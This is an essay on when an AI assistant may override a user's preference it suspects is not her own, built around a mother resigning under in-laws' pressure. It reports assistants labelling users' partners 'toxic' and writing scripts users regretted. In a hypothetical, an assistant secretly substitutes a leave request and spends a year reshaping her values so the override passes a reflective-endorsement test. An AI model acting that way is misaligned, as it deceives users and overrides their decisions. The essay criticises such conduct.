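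A transcript seldom shows a person's lasting principles, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that make distortion more likely. "Value judgment distortion potential" arises when a user hands over moral judgments, or her understanding of her own values, to the assistant. They grade it from none to severe. The examples in the last column of the following table are invented.

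| Grade | What the classifier looks for | How it might appear in the woman's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps her clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | She asks for help thinking it through, and the assistant asks what matters most to her |
| Mild | She occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps her authority | She asks once whether it would be selfish to go on working |
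| Moderate | She regularly relies on it for value judgments, and it becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | She keeps asking whether she is a good mother, and it keeps telling her |
| Severe | She systematically hands over moral judgment | She says that she trusts only the assistant to tell her what is right |

These grades measure the risk that the assistant will distort a user's values, not whether a preference she already held is adaptive. If the woman states her view about mothers and asks for a letter, the conversation would probably score "none", even if her in-laws had spent years talking her into that view. Another woman might be sure of her decision but so anxious that she asks five times whether it makes her a bad mother. Her conversation could score "moderate", although the decision is her own.

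An AI that overrides a user's preference could create the danger that Sharma and colleagues describe. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

### How well the classifiers worked

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on seven scales. Three covered distortion of beliefs, values and actions, and four covered conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or dependence on the assistant.

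To check the grades, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus matched the human grade exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

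In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter also missed about 12 percent of those that the full classifiers would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues compared the filter's results with the larger model's, not with human judgments, and they did not report a false-alarm rate for either stage.

A scale called "authority projection" was supposed to identify users who subordinate themselves to the assistant, for instance by calling it "Master". It also flagged users who made the assistant call *them* "Master". These conversations contained words that suggest submission, but the model misidentified who was submitting. Similarly, a classifier looking for deference to in-laws could easily flag a woman who quotes her mother-in-law's demands in order to complain about them.

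### How often distortion appeared, and how users rated it

In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments at 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, but less than 1 percent of those on software development did.

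In the value-judgment cases, the assistant often judged people in the user's life, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them. In the action cases, the assistant commonly wrote complete scripts for personal messages. Some users sent these and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The woman could also regret sending a letter she asked for and meant to send, if its warm phrases aren't ones she would use.

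Sharma and colleagues also looked for distortion that had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They found no cases of distorted values, but their method depended on users returning to the same conversation and reporting the distortion, so it would miss people who hadn't noticed their values shift.

Ratings are poor evidence of whether a conversation served the user well. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made inauthentic judgments, though the researchers had found no clear examples for checking the value-judgment classifier. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated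 their conversations favorably. These samples include only people who chose to give a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Training on approval may not solve the problem either. The team used a preference model, a program that scores answers for use in training, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, but the result is tentative because the program that graded the replies was noisy.

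The study also covers only one company's product, and each transcript appears without the user's other conversations. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or their rating habits had changed. They warn that their findings give a broad picture, not precise estimates. That is enough to notice a pattern across a million people, but a decision about one woman's letter needs much more evidence.

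### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the cases it flags if what it looks for is rare. Suppose an assistant holds one million conversations, 500 of which contain an inauthentic preference, and the classifier detects 95 percent of those and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 475 conversations correctly and 9,995 wrongly.

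It correctly flags 475 people. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,500, which is 9,995 people whose preferences are their own. Only 475 of the 10,470 flags are right, or about 4.5 percent. In general, if *s* is the share of true cases, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = *ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*))

For a flag to be right half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Even then, the flag would fall just short of the civil standard of proof, which requires more than even odds.

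| True cases per million | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 95,000 | 180,000 | 35% |

The last two rows show what might happen at a specialised service. If one in ten of the charity's members had an inauthentic preference, about 91 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. But the false-alarm rate probably wouldn't stay at 1 percent. In a general sample, most conversations are about things like spreadsheets and recipes, which are easy to rule out. The charity's members nearly all write about family pressure, so it is hard to tell those who have made up their own minds from those who haven't. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, about two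 flags in three would be wrong.

Nobody knows the real figures. The hypothetical rate of 500 in a million is not supported by its closeness to the rate of severe value-judgment potential on Claude.ai, because the two are rates of different things. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require people whose preferences are known to be authentic. Human labels on transcripts can't identify them, because the labeller has as little information about the woman's life as the model does.

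More evidence can help if it is independent. In the first row of the table, the odds are about 21 to 1 against a flag being right. To make the odds even, new evidence would have to be about 21 times as likely to appear when the preference is inauthentic as when it isn't. A second model reading the same message won't provide that, because it is likely to misread the same phrases, but new information from the woman herself might.

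The odds also limit what a flag can justify. If the assistant overrode every flagged request, it would mistreat 21 people for each one it correctly identified. To justify this, the benefit to that one person would have to be at least 21 times the harm to each of the others, and this assumes that overriding her helps at all, which Khader doubts. Rewriting a resignation letter would not realistically meet that condition. Asking a question is much easier to justify, because a woman who didn't need to be asked can answer in a line and still get her letter.

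Asking a question still does some harm when the system asks so many people. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million chatbot conversations a day as an illustration. At that volume, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce nearly a million mistaken questions a day. If each implied that the user didn't know her own mind, the assistant would insult many people to reach a few. A flag should therefore prompt only a question that would be useful to someone whose mind is made up, such as whether she has looked into extended leave.

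### When the mistakes fall on some users more than others

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of the million users live with their extended families, and the classifier wrongly flags 6 percent of them but only 0.44 percent of everyone else. The average is still about 1 percent, but roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong flags are for users in that group, probably because the classifier treats their ordinary arrangements as signs of pressure.

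Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological measures to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a Chinese model, in both English and Chinese. The models' answers put more weight on a person's ties to others in Chinese and on independence in English. An AI system might therefore be more suspicious of a woman's preference for deferring to her in-laws if she writes in English than if she writes in Chinese, even when her family and her reasons are the same. The study didn't test judgments of authenticity, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

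Telling the model which culture to judge from may not reliably correct the leaning. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural values changed with the format of the questions, that agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others, and that models behaved erratically when told to adopt a particular cultural perspective. These results are also a reason not to read too much into any single questionnaire, including those that seem to show a stable Western or Chinese outlook.

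The charity therefore can't rely on a general cultural score and has to test the judgment it intends to use. When it swaps family details to see whether the model's judgment changes, it should also vary the language of the request. Sharma and colleagues validated their classifiers only on English conversations, so reusing their prompts wouldn't show how well the model reads a message in Punjabi. Until the charity has enough examples to estimate false alarms among its Punjabi-speaking members, it should keep the flag off for them and give everyone the same information about leave.

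## Asking whether the user endorses the preference on reflection

The obvious way to get new evidence is to ask the woman whether she endorses her wish to resign. On a procedural account of autonomy, her endorsement can also make the wish hers, provided she endorses it in the right way. Philosophers disagree about what the right way is, and their tests can give different results for the same person.

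### From approval to answerability

Harry Frankfurt based his test on desires about desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it, but he wants to act on a different desire. According to course notes from Pomona College on Frankfurt's 1971 account, the addict's will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no wishes about which of his desires he acts on.

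The woman would pass Frankfurt's later test of wholehearted identification if she wants to resign and is glad that she wants to. She would fail if she is ashamed of wanting to, and plenty of new parents feel something like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who face several kinds of oppression at once can have preferences that conflict, and that Diana Meyers wants an account of authenticity that allows for this. These people will often fail the test if a designer counts mixed feelings as failure.

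Gerald Dworkin is another early defender of higher-order approval. Theories like his and Frankfurt's can require that a person has reflected on her preference, or only that she is able to. The second requirement is easier to meet for a user who writes just two lines about resigning. She may have thought about it for months without telling the assistant, and she only needs to be able to change her mind if she found a reason to.

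John Christman's condition for authenticity is weaker than approval. In his early version, a desire was authentic if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been paying attention. His later version requires only that she not turn against the desire when she reflects on how it arose.

Suppose the woman finds on her phone that her mother-in-law has sent her an article about nurseries every week since the pregnancy. She can resent the articles and still pass Christman's test, as long as she doesn't reject the wish itself. Only she can apply the test properly, since the assistant never saw the articles.

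Andrea Westlund argues that someone is autonomous if she is disposed to hold herself answerable for her commitments when others criticise them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts as self-governing only the one who will listen to a critic and reply, even if the critic never persuades her. An assistant could easily misapply this test, because a woman who ignores its questions may be willing to answer her sister's. She also doesn't owe a justification to software she is using to write a letter.

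### Endorsing the wish or accepting the override

All these tests concern whether the woman endorses her wish. A system that is considering doing something other than what she asked should instead ask whether she consents to being overridden.

The difference is easiest to see when she doesn't reply. If the assistant will write the letter only after she endorses her wish, she gets no letter. If it needs her agreement only to depart from her request, she gets the letter she asked for. The consent question therefore requires the system to obtain her permission, without requiring her to prove anything.

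She can also answer the two questions differently. Someone may have serious doubts about resigning and still not want a chatbot to settle them.

| Does she stand behind the wish? | Does she accept being overridden? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Write the letter |
| No, or she isn't sure | No | Write the letter and offer to talk about her doubts |
| Yes | Yes; she once asked it to make her wait a night before any big decision | Write the letter and hold it until morning |
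| No, or she isn't sure | Yes; she asks for a leave request instead | Write the leave request, and tell her that the resignation letter is still available |

In every row, the user's answer to the consent question determines whether the assistant may depart from her request. Her view of the wish affects only what further help the assistant should offer. A designer can therefore treat the endorsement question as an offer of help that the user can ignore without losing anything.

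People almost never agree to have a preference overridden, so this rule comes close to banning overrides. That is roughly the right result when most flags of inauthenticity are wrong. The rule still lets the assistant respond to violence or coercion.

### A leading question and a fair one

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. They also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

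An assistant that suspects a woman's in-laws are pressuring her to resign might ask, "Are you sure you want to give up your career because your husband's parents disapprove?" The question implies that she is resigning because of them. "Give up your career" presents resigning as a sacrifice, and "are you sure" implies that a sensible person wouldn't be. She would have to reject all three implications to get her resignation letter. A leading question can also encourage her to resign, as in "Shall I finish this so that you can focus on your baby?"

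A fairer version would be: "You mentioned your in-laws' view. Are you comfortable with how you reached this decision, or would you like to talk it through? The letter is below either way." It mentions only an influence she brought up herself, offers both answers in similar terms, and gives her the letter whichever she chooses. For the consent question, the assistant could ask whether she would like the letter now or tomorrow morning. Any wording of the first question would still draw some attention to her in-laws.

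Designers can check their wording by trying it on someone making the opposite choice, such as a member of the charity whose mother nagged her into going back to work early. If the model would never ask her whether she is comfortable with how she decided, it shouldn't ask the woman who is resigning. The charity can also swap the order of the two answers for a random half of its members. If 30 percent choose to talk when that option comes first but only 15 percent when it comes last, the order explains much of what the charity took for reflection.

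### When to ask

The assistant should ask only if an answer could change what it does next, and only after it has ruled out ordinary explanations for the preference, such as the cost of childcare when a user wants to quit her job. If it is only drafting her resignation letter, it can give her the question and the draft together, because she still has to send the letter herself. If it has access to her email, it should ask before sending anything, because she may not be able to withdraw her resignation once her manager has read it.

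If a reply contains both the question and the resignation letter, the question should come first. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people, after making a choice, valued the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. A woman who has just read a warm, finished letter may feel surer about resigning than she did before.

Hunger, stress and a heavy mental load also change what people want. If she writes at three in the morning with the baby awake, the assistant might offer to look at the letter again with her the next day. It shouldn't withhold the letter until then unless she has asked it to.

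### How far to trust one answer

Even a fair, well-timed question produces only one answer, and people don't always answer the same question the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's answers change. Participants read about pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they drank before diagnosis.

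Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed all the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided. People who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models from two sessions agreed a little less the further apart the sessions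 were.

Some participants came to rely more on the feature they thought most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish. A designer would want to respect a change that came from reflection and ignore one that came from fatigue, but can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

The study's participants were laypeople judging strangers in an invented emergency, while the woman is deciding about her own life. She may be much steadier than they were because she has lived with the decision for weeks. But resigning involves many competing considerations, and participants wavered most in cases like that. The study can't be used to estimate an error rate for her, but its results make it unreasonable to assume that one hesitant reply reveals her real wish.

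A hesitant reply wouldn't settle the matter even if it were fairly good evidence. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier flagged 475 people correctly and 9,995 wrongly. Suppose the assistant asks all of them whether they endorse the preference, and 60 percent of the correctly flagged people express doubt but only 10 percent of the others do. Then 285 doubters have an inauthentic preference and about 1,000 don't, so the classifier was right about only 22 percent of the doubters. The assistant has good reason to offer the doubters a conversation, but not to override their preferences.

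### Why the assistant should ask only once

Repeating the question looks like a way to get a more reliable answer. It would be if the assistant recorded every reply and went by the majority. But a system that is looking for permission to override may treat a single wobble as permission. If a woman who has made up her mind has a 10 percent chance of sounding unsure each time, and the chances are independent, five questions will produce at least one unsure reply 41 percent of the time:

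1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The replies wouldn't really be independent, because she would notice that the assistant kept asking. She might get annoyed and insist, or start to wonder what was wrong with her answer.

Paul Benson describes a more extreme version of the same process. A physician treats his excitable, passionate wife as mentally unstable, and she gradually loses her sense of her own worth. She doesn't resist, because a scientific establishment she trusts supports his reasons. Her ability to reason is intact, but Benson thinks she has lost her autonomy. A user who considers an assistant knowledgeable and impartial could similarly lose confidence in herself if it kept asking whether she meant what she said.

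The assistant should therefore ask once about each decision. It can raise the matter again if she invites it to or if something relevant has changed, such as her employer announcing a new leave policy. It should then give the new information as its reason.

### Consent given in advance

People often think less clearly at three in the morning, so a user might prefer to give her instructions earlier. A member of the charity's service could write in March, "If I ever ask you at night to help me quit, make me wait until morning." Laukkonen and colleagues favour this kind of guidance, which the user has consented to, and it is better evidence of permission than anything the assistant could infer from her old messages.

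But the person who gave the permission may have changed by the time the assistant uses it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this happens. People learn facts, discover what they enjoy, reflect, drift in their preferences or adapt to what is available. They also change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better.

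When a person's preference changes only because she has learned something, an AI system can aim at what she would want if she knew more. If the woman instructed the assistant in March without knowing what childcare costs, it can reasonably give more weight to what she wants now that she has found out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach fails when her values have changed. If having a child has transformed what she cares about, her new preferences are no more or less informed than her old ones, and better information won't show which the assistant should follow. To combine them, someone would have to decide how much weight to give her past, present and future selves.

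Advance consent is safest when it covers something small. A night's delay or a reminder of what she said in March leaves the decision to her, whereas permission to rewrite her letters would let her past wishes override her present ones. The instruction should specify which situations it applies to and lapse after a few months unless she renews it. She must also be able to cancel it. If cancelling took effect immediately, the delay would be useless just when she had wanted it to apply, so she could agree that a cancellation takes effect the next morning, but it shouldn't take longer than that.

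A box the user ticked when she signed up doesn't count as this kind of consent, and neither does a setting her husband chose when he created the account.

### When the system has changed the person who answers

A developer might also ask users afterwards whether they are glad about what the assistant did. Kanwal and Tran turn a version of this idea into a formal constraint on AI systems. They treat alignment as the problem of controlling how a system influences people's preferences over time, and they propose several limits on that influence. For reflective endorsement, a policy (a rule for choosing the system's actions) is admissible if

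J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

The symbols have the following meanings:

- τ is the trajectory, the full record of what happens from the start to time T. It includes the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the system's actions and the way it presents things to her.
- T is the time at which she looks back.
- θ_T is the state of her preferences at that time, from passing wants to lasting values.
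- D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the trajectory when she judges it by θ_T. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative.
- J_refl is the cost that the policy has to keep down, which here is just D_refl.
- ε_refl is the limit on dissatisfaction, which the designer chooses.

The test uses θ_T to judge the outcome, so a system can pass by changing θ_T. Suppose the woman gives her job a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Keeping the job is worth *w* to her and resigning is worth 1 − *w*. Her dissatisfaction is how much more the option she didn't get is worth to her than the one she got, and the test limits it to 0.1.

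When she asks for the letter, *w* is 0.3. Without telling her, the assistant writes a request for leave instead, and she stays employed. By her own standards, this outcome is worth 0.3, and she could have had one worth 0.7. Her dissatisfaction is the difference, 0.4, so the override fails.

Now suppose the assistant spends the next year praising working mothers and steering her away from women who were happy to leave work. By the end, *w* has risen to 0.8, so keeping her job is worth 0.8 and resigning 0.2. Her dissatisfaction is now zero and the same override passes, even though the assistant deceived her about the letter.

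Kanwal and Tran also limit how far a system may move a user's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy, π₀. Δ(t) is the gap between the user's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy and under the baseline. Every Δ(t) must stay within a maximum, δ_max, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget, B. In the example, suppose that *w* would have stayed at 0.3 without the assistant's campaign and that the campaign raised it evenly over twelve months. The gap reaches 0.5, and the monthly gaps add up to 3.25, so a budget of 1 would rule the policy out.

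This blocks the trick, but the result depends on the baseline. If her in-laws had spent years shaping her wishes before she opened the app, a baseline of no intervention would preserve their influence and limit only the assistant's. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such a baseline is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They also leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, and no system can observe *w* directly. The formulas are more useful for helping a reviewer identify concerns than for certifying a product.

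A developer can apply the lesson without formulas by treating regret and gratitude differently. If the woman looks back and wishes the assistant had done what she asked, that counts against the override. If she is grateful, her gratitude doesn't justify the override, because the assistant may have produced it, and users already rate many conversations favourably that risk disempowering them. When the developer asks for her verdict, it should show her the original request beside what the assistant wrote. If she never learnt that the assistant had departed from her request, her approval wouldn't be an endorsement of that change.

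### A wife who endorses her own servility

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a problem for anyone who relies on endorsement. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his career. She doesn't do this in exchange for his deference in other matters, and she tends not to form interests of her own. *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 2012; first published in 1973) starts from a puzzle about people like her. Servility seems to be a moral defect, but if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else appears to have a right to complain.

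The wife passes Frankfurt's test because she seems entirely wholehearted, and she probably passes Christman's too. Westlund better explains what is wrong. If the wife answers a critic at all, her husband's reasons govern what she says, so she isn't answering for herself. If an assistant asked why she wanted to move, she would give his new job as the reason.

Westlund's diagnosis may be correct, but it doesn't give an assistant grounds to override the wife. She would probably defer to the assistant as well. If it asked whether it could change her letter, she might well agree because it seemed to know best, and her consent would count for no more than her endorsement. Overriding her would only give her the assistant to obey as well as her husband. Hill thinks her failing is that she doesn't treat herself as a moral equal, and disregarding what she says seems unlikely to teach her to.

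The assistant can still disagree with her, perhaps by asking what she would miss about her present city or mentioning that her friendships count too. Then it should write what she asked for. Some deferential people will stay deferential as a result, but the wife is a philosopher's hypothetical example, and many real women who look like her from the outside are making the kind of bargain Narayan describes.

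### Reflection that someone else has shaped

A milder problem affects many more people. Reflection won't expose a norm if the person uses that same norm to judge her preference. Benson's student will judge her spending on beauty treatments by the same belief about looks that led her to spend the money. The woman who is resigning might similarly ask herself whether a good mother would go back to work, and answer with her in-laws' idea of a good mother.

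Meyers responds by proposing to help people reflect better without dictating what they conclude. She describes education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One invited them to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture, which let them separate the faith from the custom. The charity could do something similar by introducing the woman to two members with similar families, one who resigned and one who didn't. Giving her real new options would test her preference even better, but they take longer to arrange than a conversation.

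If the assistant leads the user's reflection, it may become another influence that she doesn't recognize. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Someone persuaded by an open argument understands how and why her beliefs changed and can authentically endorse the new ones, while someone who discovers she was manipulated feels "played" and can't make sense of her own motives. Jones and Bergen admit that there may be no clear line, since a persuader can mislead people by selecting which true facts to mention.

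As a rough check based on Christman's condition, the developer can ask whether the woman would reject her new view if she saw everything the assistant had done to bring it about, including the facts it left out and its reasons for raising the subject. If the assistant mentioned a career break because she might not know about it, she would have little to object to. She would probably object more to a year of selected articles. The check works only if the developer keeps a record of what the assistant did and lets her see it.

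### Values that people refuse to weigh

Some questions do harm no matter how fairly the assistant words them, especially questions about the sacred values that Engel describes. A community treats a sacred value as infinitely valuable, so even comparing it with other goods violates it. Asking a mother what salary would persuade her to give up her child insults her, whatever she answers.

Suppose a user wants help closing her shop so that she can look after her dying father, as her faith requires. A model might infer that she has learnt to put herself last. Asking her to list the pros and cons would invite her to treat her duty to him as one consideration among several. She may feel guilty for doing so, or conclude that the model sees her religion as a sign of a psychological problem. Engel argues that anyone deciding whether and how to intervene must take into account the distress of trying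 to change such values.

The assistant can ask about questions her duty leaves open, such as whether she would rather sell the shop or find someone to run it. If it isn't sure whether a value is sacred to her, it can first ask whether she wants to discuss the decision or only the practical steps. She can then decline without having to deliberate.

The assistant can help the user with the shop without first making her defend her faith, and doing so doesn't mean it endorses the value. It can still tell her about carer's leave, or respond if she says that her brother threatens her when she goes out. These responses matter because the approach might otherwise protect oppressive norms, since a mother-in-law can call obedience sacred too.

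### People who can explain themselves

Any test that depends on explanation favours people who are good at explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this problem for accounts like Westlund's. Someone who has fully embraced an oppressive norm will often be confident enough to explain her commitment to it, and so will pass the test. A person with more doubts, or less practice at arguing, may do worse even if her wish is just as much her own.

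Suppose an assistant asks two mothers who want to resign whether they are comfortable with their decision. One, a barrister, sends three well-organised paragraphs about attachment, money and her plans to return. The other, a cleaner writing in her third language, replies, "I want be with him." A model that scored their reasons would probably rate the barrister's preference as more reliable. The assistant might then ask the cleaner a second round of questions, which she would find harder to answer than the first.

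The cleaner's answer is complete. Marilyn Friedman allows that reflective endorsement needn't be conscious or highly deliberate, and she counts emotions as a way of attending to what matters. The assistant shouldn't grade replies at all. The consent question is easier for people in the cleaner's position because "no" answers it as well as a long explanation would.

Developers can test for this bias by writing several versions of a user's explanation for one decision, from fluent to halting, with the same facts in each. If the halting versions lead to more follow-up questions or more altered letters, the system is favoring fluency, and the developer should stop it from using the quality of a user's explanation as evidence of whether the preference is authentic.

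## Telling the user about the judgment and letting them challenge it

The woman who is resigning can dispute the service's doubt about her wish only if she knows about it. Suppose the charity's model flags her message under the rule that the charity's members approved. The rule covers a member who seems to have absorbed her relatives' view and whose basic well-being would suffer if she stopped work, and the woman has mentioned that she would have no money of her own. The model writes her letter exactly as she asked, but because of the flag it puts information about leave above the letter.

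This is a mild intervention, and she might be glad of the information. But she would probably assume that every member sees the same advice, and she couldn't guess that the service has now recorded doubts about her judgment.

### What a usable notice contains

To challenge the judgment, she needs to know:

1. that the system judged her preference possibly not her own;
2. which criterion it applied;
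3. what evidence it took from her, in her own words where possible;
4. what it did differently as a result;
5. how to reverse the judgment and its effects.

If the notice leaves out the criterion, she can't argue that it doesn't cover her. If it leaves out the evidence, she can't point out that the model misread a sentence. Here is a bad notice:

> To better support your well-being, we've personalised this response. Your feelings are valid, and we're here whenever you're ready to talk.

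It contains none of the five items, and it implies that she has something to talk about and isn't ready to. A good notice is less soothing:

> Our system flagged your wish to resign as possibly not your own, because you wrote that you had come to agree with your in-laws and would have no money of your own. Under a rule our members approved for that situation, we put information about leave above your letter but didn't change the letter itself. You can delete the flag now, without giving a reason, by pressing "Not true of me".

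Staff may be uncomfortable sending this notice, because it tells a member that software flagged her preference as possibly not her own. The classifier will have wrongly flagged many of the people who receive it. Softer wording would only hide the judgment. If the charity isn't willing to send the notice, it shouldn't act on the flag. It can instead give every member the information about leave, without judging anyone.

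A notice can also put her in danger if her husband reads her phone. When members join, the charity should ask where they want to receive these notices, and it should keep the details out of lock-screen previews.

### Who hears the challenge, and what happens meanwhile

Researchers disagree about what contestability requires. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) collects several definitions. In one, by Hirsch and colleagues, human controllers step in before a machine's prediction takes effect. A charity worker could meet that definition by correcting flags in an office, without the woman hearing of them. The paper builds on a definition that also requires a procedural relationship between the controllers and the people affected by the decisions.

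*Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses administrative law to make a similar distinction. Tools that let experts probe a model may improve its decisions, but a person affected by a decision needs the means to appeal it, including enough information to do so meaningfully. Her appeal doesn't have to go through the system that made the decision.

The charity then has to decide who should hear the woman's objection. The same model would answer fastest, but it would be rereading the message it may have misread. A second model is likely to misread the same phrases. A person can ask about things the message left out, but has to read a private conversation, and the woman may not want a charity worker who knows her aunt to see it. The charity could let the software delete the flag as soon as she objects, and involve a person only if she asks for one.

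She may also want help making her case. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) studies American public defenders, who contest the output of AI systems on their clients' behalf. It cites earlier research in Amsterdam which found that citizens can struggle to understand the measures used to evaluate a model. It also cites work suggesting that records of a system's uncertainty and performance can support a challenge. If the charity knows that two flags in three are wrong, it should publish that figure. An adviser could then cite it without understanding the classifier.

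Submissions to an Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics, which *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed, identified what a person can object to as a policy question that someone has to answer first. The user might say that the model misquoted her, missed a fact, or applied the rule to a situation it wasn't written for. She might also think the rule itself is bad, and the charity should pass that objection to the members who set the criteria. A bare "no" should count too, because requiring reasons would favour people who are practised at arguing.

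The charity should have a stricter time limit than she does. She may not notice the flag for months, so she should be able to object for as long as the charity keeps it or it affects her replies. If she asks for a person to review the flag, the charity might set a limit of one working day, after which the flag lapses automatically if nobody has reviewed it.

If a user challenges the system's judgment that her wish to resign is inauthentic, the system should give her the resignation letter she asked for while the challenge is pending. What happens in the meantime often decides the outcome, since a successful appeal doesn't help her if the deadline to resign has passed.

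Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of a contestation process matters because it affects people's satisfaction and how fair they think the process is. An organisation could exploit this with a friendly appeals page that never changes anything. How often appeals lead to flags being removed is better evidence that the process works than how members rate the page.

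### Whether her objection should settle the matter

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) suggests that developers can make a system's decisions contestable by letting users override them. There is a strong case for making this the default for judgments about authenticity, because the user has far more information about her life than the classifier does. Suppose she has asked for a draft of a letter. If the system wrongly accepts her objection, she can still choose not to send the letter, whereas if it wrongly rejects her objection, it takes over a decision that was hers.

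Also, no document could prove that her wish is authentic, whereas an adult whom a system mistakes for a child can show a passport. If the charity required proof, it would decide nearly every case against its members.

The argument against letting users challenge the judgment is that their objections are least reliable when they come from the people the safeguard is meant to protect. The Deferential Wife would object at once, as would a woman whose husband was standing behind her, so a flag that users can remove with one press of a button might seem pointless.

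Telling the user still has some use. Before she objects, the woman has seen the information about leave and a reason for it, and she may think about both later. Refusing her objection wouldn't help, because the system can't tell the Deferential Wife from the many women who object because the flag is wrong.

A designer might still keep a few exceptions:

- When there are signs of violence or an immediate danger to life, the system can keep offering help after she objects, and an agent can pause before an irreversible action.
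- If someone else may be using her account, the service can check who is writing before it sends anything.
- If she asked in advance for a night's delay, her cancellation can take effect the next morning, as she agreed.

These depend on danger, identity or her own consent. None of them requires the system to go on believing that her wish is inauthentic.

### How ChatGPT switched models in emotional conversations

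OpenAI, for example, set aside ChatGPT users' choice of model because of what their messages seemed to reveal about their state of mind, although it didn't call anyone's preferences inauthentic. It did this with few of these arrangements in place.

Many users valued GPT-4o for its warmth. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also said it had fixed faults in how GPT-5 routed requests between models.

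On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models spend longer on context and follow safety guidelines more consistently.

Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT's replies had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It did so one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that such topics covered much more than acute distress. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, reported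 that users couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't particularly clear when a switch happened.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October if the user had selected a non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would still tell users which model they were using only when asked. The notes list no later change to this routing through May 2026.

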